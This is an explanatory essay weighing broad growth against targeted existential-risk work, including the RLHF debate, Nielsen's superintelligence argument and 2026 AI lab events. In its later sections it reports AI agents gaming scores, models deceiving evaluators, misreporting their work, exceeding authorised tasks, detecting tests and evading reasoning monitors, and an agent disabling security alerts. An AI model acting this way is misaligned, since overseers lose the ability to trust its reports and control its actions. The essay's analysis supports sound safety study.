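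Crawford wondered whether the two groups disagreed only about priority and neglectedness, but he didn't think that was all of it. They also seem to disagree about what happens if nobody intervenes. In a written debate, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford, 2024), Crawford says that effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while his own community sees it as fragile. Most inventive periods in history died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. One more advocate for growth has little counterfactual impact if growth will continue anyway, but might matter a great deal if growth is fragile.

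People also disagree about whether growth makes the world safer. One commenter on Crawford's post compared promoting technology in general to buying a stock index, because it advances dangerous technologies along with useful ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, are still a serious danger more than 70 years after their invention. Another commenter answered that richer and more stable societies are less likely to fall into arms races, and that inventions such as mRNA vaccines protect against pandemics.

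A third commenter's simple simulation shows how hard this is to settle. Every project in the world economy has a quality score Q, drawn from a bell curve. A good project does Q³ units of good and a bad one does |Q|⁷ units of harm, on the assumption that destroying the world is easier than improving it. If the average project scores 0.6 standard deviations above zero, the world loses on average, but at 0.7 it gains. The exponents are invented, and nobody can measure the quality of the world's projects that precisely, which is a reason to choose work whose effects are easier to trace. Another commenter noted that only a small part of general growth reaches either the most harmful activities or the efforts to avert disaster, so narrow work has much more leverage.

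### Trading progress for safety

Bostrom's best-known argument for putting risk reduction first, from a 2003 paper, starts from the fact that galaxies last for billions of years. Reaching a technologically advanced future ten million years later would therefore use up at most about 1% of the available time. So cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, at least to a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible.

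Crawford asked whether, by the same logic, a 0.001% reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. He thought this looked like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify any sacrifice. One commenter accepted the trade in the abstract. Another would not accept a delay of ten million years for 0.001%, but didn't address Crawford's delay, which was 1,000 times shorter. The same commenter pointed out that Bostrom doesn't rely entirely on total utilitarianism.

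The acceptable delay depends on how long civilisation is likely to last. In a discussion of Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), a commenter quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as expecting advanced civilisation to last only another 600 or 700 years. The table assumes that every year of civilisation is equally valuable.

| Civilisation lasts | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by 1 point | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by 0.001 points |
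|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 7 years | 2.6 days |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 10,000 years |

Growth rates also matter more over Cowen's time horizon. Daniel calculates that 500 years of growth at 3% a year instead of 2% would make the world roughly 100 times richer. He considers the difference negligible over billions of years, because limits on energy and space must end exponential growth within a few thousand years at most.

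Crawford wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years, a longer horizon than Cowen's. But he doesn't trust his ability to extrapolate that far, and he cares more about people who exist now than about people who might exist later. He suspected that this preference could be the crux of his disagreement with Bostrom, and said that his view might change if people were already immortal. If so, better evidence about growth or risk might not change his mind, because the disagreement is partly about values.

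Other critics accept the long time horizon but doubt that survival is all that matters. Beckstead notes that slightly better moral values in the next generation could improve the whole future by some fraction, just as a small cut in risk does. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that a future without a catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of its potential. Raising that 10% to 11% is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. Bostrom's own rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He regards this rule as neutral between broad and targeted approaches.

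The commenter who accepted Crawford's trade in principle objected that, in practice, nobody really knows what a 0.001% reduction looks like. Someone asking for a billion dollars to pursue "Strategy X" could probably convince the commenter that it had at least a 0.001% chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a 0.001% chance of averting extinction saves 80,000 lives in expectation at $12,500 each, which is worse than the $5,000 per life that Thorstad quotes for bed nets. At 0.01%, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, and Strategy X is far better than bed nets. Someone reading the proposal probably could not tell these two probabilities apart.

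But people can sometimes estimate even smaller reductions. In a discussion of JonahS (2013), *Can we know what to do about AI?*, the researcher Carl Shulman put the cost of asteroid tracking at about $100 million and generously estimated that it removed a one in a million risk of extinction. That is a tenth of Crawford's 0.001%. Scientists can estimate this because asteroids have hit the Earth throughout its history, whereas Strategy X has no comparable record.

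Many existential-risk researchers also deny that they rely on tiny probabilities. One commenter replying to Crawford guessed that the AI safety community as a whole could cut existential risk by about three percentage points. Crawford answered that a particular programme should be judged by the difference it makes. Another commenter replied that, by that standard, a single donation to a referendum campaign for pro-innovation reforms would also be a Pascal's mugging, since it is very unlikely to change the result.

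### Choosing which technology comes first

Differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that a hazard doesn't arrive before its remedy. Suppose a new biological weapon becomes possible in 2040, a defence follows in 2050, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%. Developing the defence five years earlier cuts it to about 5%, but developing both five years earlier leaves it at about 10%.

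Crawford has suggested that the best way to reduce large risks might be to speed up progress, and the same example shows how that could work. If everything took half as long from 2030 onwards, the weapon would arrive in 2035 and the defence in 2040, so the dangerous period would last only five years and the risk would again be about 5%. This depends on the annual risk staying the same. If faster progress also doubled the number of people able to build the weapon each year, the benefit could disappear.

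In his debate with Collier, Crawford agrees that people can and should steer technology, but asks how anyone knows in advance which technologies will be beneficial. He hears more general advocacy for steering than detailed analysis of particular fields, and says that without such analysis, steering quickly turns into calls to slow or pause a whole field. Collier answers with the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on security for DNA synthesis machines, virus monitoring in wastewater and germicidal ultraviolet light, very little of which involves regulation. Crawford supports this kind of work. Effective altruists like the ultraviolet light because it might stop an engineered pandemic, and he likes it because it might nearly eliminate ordinary respiratory disease, so the two sides can fund the same project while still disagreeing.

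Technologies are harder to rank when they could be either a danger or a defence. Collier recalls that Bostrom, in the essay introducing differential development, thought humanity might have to build advanced AI faster to protect itself from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford takes this as an example of how hard it is to predict the details that matter. Acting on a mistaken ranking could be worse than doing nothing, because it might speed up the greater danger.

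### What history shows about foresight

Supporters of broad work often appeal to history. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes Brian Tomasik, who imagines an altruist in 1800 trying to guess which specific issue will matter centuries later. The altruist would almost certainly have guessed wrong, but might have been right to promote peace, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone. Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who tries to prevent human extinction by spending his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. Investment or scientific discovery would have helped more, because growth eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

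Ord replies that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about 1950. A person in 1500 had almost no existential risk to reduce, so the failure of targeted work at that time is weak evidence about whether it would work now. The growth that Branwen recommends also led to nuclear weapons. Branwen's example is good evidence that general progress made later people healthier and richer, but much weaker evidence that it made them safer.

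A better test would look at what happened when people made long-range predictions and acted on them. In 2013, JonahS began looking for such cases to judge whether anyone could usefully prepare for advanced AI. He and a collaborator had listed people who looked at least ten years ahead. Shulman warned that many of the cases are famous because the predictions were right or had a large impact, which made the list's ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless". JonahS thought this was too strong. But if 1,000 people make such predictions, ten are right, and historians remember all ten successes but only ten failures, foresight seems to work half the time when it works 1% of the time.

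The search could also miss successes. When Beckstead suggested more cases, JonahS excluded long building projects, retirement saving and some legislation because people had clear precedents for them. Excluding them makes sense when the question is about unprecedented technology, but it leaves out many cases where people plan decades ahead and get it right.

The strongest success among the cases discussed is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Scientists had confirmed the link by experiment, so governments didn't have to rely on a speculative forecast. Asteroid tracking also rests on evidence about a known hazard, though JonahS noted that no one yet knows what its effect will be. The failures include William Miller's 1833 prediction that Christ would return in 1843. His followers distributed 600,000 copies of their publications in New York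 alone in five months. Military planning also failed when the major navies treated the ram as a battleship's main weapon for about 30 years in the nineteenth century, though it hardly ever sank an enemy ironclad.

These cases suggest that targeted work is more promising when people can measure the hazard and test the remedy before a disaster, though they don't show how often foresight succeeds. By that standard, screening orders for synthetic DNA looks more like the Montreal Protocol than like designing a telephone in 1500, because the technology already exists and researchers can check whether the screening catches dangerous sequences.

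## Whether alignment research lowers or raises the risk

Alignment research has trouble meeting that standard because researchers must test their methods on today's AI systems, while the systems they fear most don't exist yet. The research may also add risk, which is the h in the formula for the value of work. A technique that makes AI safer often makes it more useful, so companies sell more of it and can afford to build its successor sooner. The best-documented dispute over this side effect concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that helped make ChatGPT a success.

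### How human ratings train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Given a question, it may answer, insult the reader or produce a list of similar questions, since all of these appear online. RLHF changes this in three steps. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In the usual version, the scores predict people's choices by this rule:

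**chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))**

If a reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers therefore don't need a person to rate every answer.

Safety researchers wanted such a method because nobody knows how to write down everything people want in a form a computer can follow. Companies wanted it because chatbots that insult customers are hard to sell. The weakness for both groups is that people reward what looks good to them. If they can't check a legal citation, they may rate a confident, made-up one higher than an honest "I don't know".

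### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), but he denies that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment. Before 2017, he writes, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and so took no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. Building the simple version let people study its failures instead of arguing about them. More ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He also worries that a safety community that avoided all useful engineering would be bad at putting its own ideas into practice.

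In a footnote he added much later, Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. He thinks this may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He estimates that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

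### How soon others would have done the work

A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had about the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (actually nearly two and a half), except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

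Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient chatbot and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that training on good example conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

The $10 billion mattered less than it seemed. Oliver put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so his figure was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does. If RLHF deserves half the credit, it accounts for 4 to 8 weeks of Oliver's estimate, while on Christiano's view it accounts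 for very little of his 1 to 4 weeks.

They also disagreed about how to assign credit. Christiano objected that if every important decision, company and invention got credit on Oliver's scale, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. Another commenter answered that counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total, since if a company needs both its founders, each is responsible for all of it.

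In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile answers, providing a rough test of how much RLHF mattered to commercial products. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Oliver concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF mainly prevents terrible answers and does little to improve good ones. That would explain why Christiano saw only modest differences in side-by-side comparisons while companies found RLHF indispensable.

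This disagreement rests on beliefs about how soon others would have developed RLHF. One critic argued that if others would have developed it anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that critics still have to weigh any harm against the benefits.

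The dilemma also assumes that research and products move together. Suppose OpenAI's team gave safety researchers RLHF in 2019 instead of 2022. If companies would have put it into products in 2022 either way, safety researchers gain three years of practice and AI arrives no sooner. But if companies would otherwise have waited until 2024, the same work brings better products forward by two years. Christiano's view is close to the first case. He says his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good. Oliver replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Oliver wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

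### Whether practice on weak systems carries over to strong ones

Critics also say that RLHF hides problems without solving them. A company may see that its chatbot is polite and conclude that alignment is under control, even though the underlying model would behave badly in situations the raters never saw.

Christiano thinks this argument overestimates how much visible failures would help. Without RLHF, he argues, companies would try "a thousand other hacks" before looking for a deep solution. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He believes RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that worry people most, such as a model learning to mislead its overseer.

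Both arguments depend on a prior belief about how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Christiano concedes that if the whole approach can't work for powerful AI, this would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", because most of the benefits would not be real. But he thinks most of the expected difficulties begin only at some unknown point after AI becomes more capable than people. He regards deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, as an open empirical question. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

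His own experience gives the critics some support. He expected debate and similar methods to start working with fairly small language models, but the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he thought. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, because researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available.

### How costly lost time is

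Agreeing on how much RLHF sped up AI development would not settle whether it did harm, because people also disagree about how much an extra week of preparation lowers existential risk. The table shows how much risk different speed-ups add under two illustrative assumptions about how much an extra year lowers that risk.

| AI arrives sooner by | If a year of preparation removes 0.1 points of risk | If it removes 1 point |
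|---|---|---|
| 4 days (Christiano's guess for his own work) | 0.001 points | 0.011 points |
| 4 weeks | 0.008 points | 0.077 points |
| 8 weeks | 0.015 points | 0.15 points |

RLHF research lowered the risk overall only if its benefits exceeded the relevant figure, and the highest figure is about 140 times the lowest.

Christiano puts a low value on the time lost, because few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk in 2018 and he expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He also thinks holding AI back now leads to more abrupt progress later, when companies realise what they have been missing and spending catches up. This would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

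A week matters more to someone who thinks governments are the bottleneck, because governments need time to pass laws even if little safety research is going on. Oliver worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would make AI much harder to regulate. Another commenter thought large companies might instead welcome rules that they could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not.

### Nielsen's argument about the power of superintelligence

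Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment research could succeed completely, so that AI systems always did what their developers intended, and still not reduce the main danger. By ASI he means artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task. He thinks the danger comes from the power such systems confer, whether people or the systems themselves use it.

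Nielsen builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which he restates in terms of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, simple technology that could end humanity. He imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had over 10,000 recruits and made nerve gas, might well have made such a request. An aligned system would refuse, but other people can remove the safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Armed forces may also want systems that don't refuse.

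Nielsen argues that alignment work can raise the risk, and gives RLHF as an example. He says it made chatbots acceptable to users, governments and the press, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. He calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway, and concludes that it almost never makes sense to do more of it. He would rather people worked on governance, a pause or slowdown, and new institutions. He also says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similar more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

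His conclusion depends on how much of the risk comes from AI escaping control and how much from what people do with it. Suppose the total risk is 20%, with 5 percentage points from the first source and 15 from the second. Perfect alignment removes the 5 points, but if faster progress raises the other 15 by a third, the total is 20% again. If the split is reversed, perfect alignment removes 15 points and the same one-third increase adds back fewer than two.

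Some people who discussed the essay thought Nielsen had underestimated what aligned AI could do. One suggested aligning it to principles such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. Another argued that governance and defensive technology only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could provide a stable, permanent solution. A third person replied that it could do so only by dissolving existing institutions, which would resist. Someone also objected to treating loss of control as secondary, because AI systems that ran enough robots and infrastructure could deprive people of basic necessities without discovering any recipe for ruin.

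The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that he regards alignment as a subsidiary goal, and that the market will probably always supply it well. He added that alignment work has probably made such a superintelligence less likely to emerge, while speeding progress towards it.

Companies advertise alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, calls its flagship GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". But customers pay to have visible failures removed. Christiano is particularly keen on research into tasks where people can't easily judge the result, and customers have much less reason to pay for that. Someone could accept Nielsen's argument about RLHF and still think this other research is neglected.

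### How much technical research could achieve

In May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked people working on long-term AI risk how much of that risk came from a lack of technical research. As Bensinger (2021) reports in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, the survey went to about 117 people, including staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university centres, and 44 replied. It asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

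| Reason for the loss | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | about 40% | 30% |

For the question about research, respondents had to compare the actual future with one in which humanity made an enormous technical effort. Bensinger's example was 10,000 top researchers working for 200 subjective years before advanced AI arrived. The answer is therefore a rough ceiling on what technical work could achieve, close to f × R in the formula. The median respondent thought even this effort would remove about 20 percentage points of risk.

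An estimate of the most that research could achieve is a poor guide to the value of a little more research. Bensinger's hypothetical effort totals two million researcher-years, so if it removed 20 percentage points of risk, the average researcher-year would remove 0.00001 points. The early years would presumably achieve far more than the later ones, but Bensinger's survey didn't include a question about how much more.

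In the comments, some people explained why they thought misalignment was a bigger risk than a lack of research. One person answered 20% for a lack of research and 90% for misaligned systems, because technical research was "necessary but not sufficient". Another, who answered 26% and 66%, thought that developers might implement a solution poorly or ignore it, that anyone who used it might lose out to competitors, or that there might be no solution at all. One person who gave similar answers to both questions reasoned that a civilisation willing to put such effort into research would also be willing to slow down, which would itself remove most of the risk.

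The sample was small and self-selected, and respondents knew that Bensinger considered the risk high. Even so, they were less worried than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On the roughly equivalent survey question, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. The results reflect opinion in 2021. By 2026 researchers had much more direct evidence about alignment, and leaders of the field ranked technical research low among the areas that should get more resources.

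### Evidence from 2026

Some of the new evidence comes from letting AI do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from April, asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a larger test from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

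**share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)**

If a method raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, it has closed half the gap to 1. The best methods improved scores on all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers submitted ideas for. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. This overstates the agents' advantage, because it compares their best methods with the average human idea. Against the best human idea, the agents' advantage was only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore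 don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

This is good evidence that p is high for failures that researchers can already measure. It is also relevant to whether human researchers are replaceable, because the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, and starting them on a human idea did not improve their results. Nielsen could say that a person doing this kind of work adds almost nothing that a company couldn't buy cheaply. Someone more optimistic about technical research could reply that the agents free people to work on failures that have no test.

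It is less clear whether methods carry over to larger or more capable models. A method that works on a model 4.7 times larger has passed a much easier test than the hundredfold difference in size that upset Christiano's forecast about debate. A more relevant experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising that same audit score, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score.

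OpenAI's news a month later was less encouraging. On 28 September, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles.

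Critics can take this as evidence that good behaviour in one model doesn't carry over to a more capable one, even at a company with years of RLHF experience. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This plan may also worry critics, because it could teach a model to hide deception better if the tests miss some of it. Defenders can answer that testing revealed the problem before release, and that the tests wouldn't exist without alignment research.

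The decision also supports Nielsen's claim that alignment work speeds up AI. Poor alignment kept a more capable model off the market, so a better technique would have let OpenAI release it in October. That wouldn't necessarily make the technique harmful, since OpenAI might otherwise have released the model despite its poor alignment.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the similar results mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. Someone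 who expects alignment to get harder as models improve could instead count them as a success.

*OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (РБК-Україна, 2026) covers an OpenAI post about the measurement problem. On 3 December, OpenAI wrote that it wants to know how models will behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". It therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Models that recognise a test don't always behave worse outside it. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about how they were being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

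Monitoring also turned up failures that a fixed test might have missed. Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a case in which a user told an agent inside OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. OpenAI also warned that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next, more capable one. Christiano could take that as a reason to keep studying each new generation, while a critic could ask how many more generations will pass before a failure is too serious to study afterwards.

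## Slowing AI development: working inside institutions or campaigning in public

One response to the risk that alignment methods may not keep up with more capable models is to delay those models. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should switch from alignment research to "buying time" for the people who were best at it. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already doing this and recommended raising the share to 40–60%. Among people who recruit for the field, they wanted to raise it from about 10% to 20–40%.

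The case for working to delay AI instead of doing alignment research relies on talent being heavy-tailed. Its proponents think the best alignment researchers may be more than 50–100 times as valuable as the median one, and a delay gives those people more time too. Suppose 300 people do alignment research and three of them are each worth 100 ordinary researchers. A year's delay then gives the field the equivalent of 597 years of an ordinary researcher's work, so an ordinary researcher who gives up a year of research only has to delay advanced AI by about 15 hours to break even.

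If 30,000 people are working to make AI more capable, a 15-hour delay cancels about 50 person-years of their work. Persuading a few engineers to change jobs wouldn't be enough to cause that delay, but a safety test that led a whole company to hold back a model might be. Larsen and colleagues recommended Beth Barnes's work on such tests, which later became the nonprofit METR. They also thought a delay would be most valuable late in AI development, because a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth 5–10 times as much as a year without them.

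They accepted that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one overtake them, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against buying time. They guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors.

Most of their examples involved working with AI companies. Other people who want a slowdown would rather campaign in public or help officials write laws.

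| Strategy | How it is supposed to lower risk | Most disputed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Work within companies | A company adopts a costly safety practice and keeps to it, rivals copy it, and researchers get more time | Whether companies keep costly promises, and whether rivals follow |
| Quiet expert work on laws | Experts draft rules, officials adopt them, and companies comply | Whether officials act without public pressure |
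| Public campaigns | Campaigners persuade voters, voters press officials, officials impose a pause or ban, and other countries join | Whether campaigning polarises the issue, and whether other countries join |

A strategy succeeds only if every step works, so doubt about one step can decide how a researcher ranks it against the alternatives. If a strategy has four steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the strategy has about a 41% chance of success. A researcher who gives one of those steps a 5% chance, and leaves the other three at 80%, would put the strategy's chance of success below 3%.

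### Whether companies keep costly promises

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent defender of changing the industry from within. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and other companies copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes it can be made safe.

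The strategy of setting an example works best for a company in the lead, so Anthropic also has to build very capable AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the rush towards superintelligence. He doesn't think this is a good trade, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field and that the strategy still partly works for a company that isn't in the lead. Someone who worries about the added risk could therefore ask Anthropic to set an example from second place.

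Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is evidence for the view that voluntary commitments are unreliable. People who hold that view should have expected the change, since the old pledge was hardest to keep when a rival was close behind, while people who trust such commitments could have expected some revision but not the loss of the central promise.

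OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already contained a similar exception. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause can reverse Amodei's mechanism, because one company's carelessness allows the others to be less careful.

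But companies have also made some real sacrifices. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead. These cases contradict sceptics who expected companies never to give up a commercial advantage, but they fit the more moderate view that companies would slow down briefly and on their own terms. Rodriguez notes that the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

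On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, stressed that the delay was only one of several costly steps. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

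Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, so part of the essay's news was already public. But the filing makes the delay more credible, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

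It is hard to tell what the delay cost. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Anthropic was also joining MSCI's global share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, as someone who believes in the Race to the Top could argue, or that they saw no real sacrifice, as a sceptic could.

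Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research that makes training more efficient can continue while the training run is delayed. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He sees more value in Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid AI progress, he expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

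Announcements of this kind are weak evidence of whether a company is sincere. If a sincere company had a 60% chance of announcing a six-week delay, and a company that mainly wanted good publicity had a 40% chance, then an announcement from Anthropic should raise someone's confidence in its sincerity from 50% to 60%. A long delay that outsiders had verified, and that made the company lose its lead, would be much stronger evidence. If a sincere company had a 30% chance of such a delay and a publicity-seeking company had a 3% chance, the same person's confidence would rise from 50% to 91%.

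### Whether officials act without public pressure

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block dangerous models. Companies would have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland supports the testing and the evaluators. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

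Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote the Transformer article on what to do when governments lose interest in AI safety. The international "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 was followed by an "AI Action Summit" in early 2025, where the US vice president said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone suggests preparing for a crisis, but also treating officials' interest as fixed and looking for policies that reduce risk while also serving their existing goals. She insists that these other benefits must be genuine. For example, a government that cares about national security may pay for experts who can measure what AI systems can do, and one that cares about growth may fund AI for developing vaccines, which would also help against engineered pathogens.

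Quiet policy work needs little public support, but its reliance on shared goals limits what it can achieve. An official who wants faster innovation may fund better monitoring but still refuse to delay a profitable model. So someone could think that quiet policy work has quite a high chance of success (p), but that success would remove quite a small share of the risk (f).

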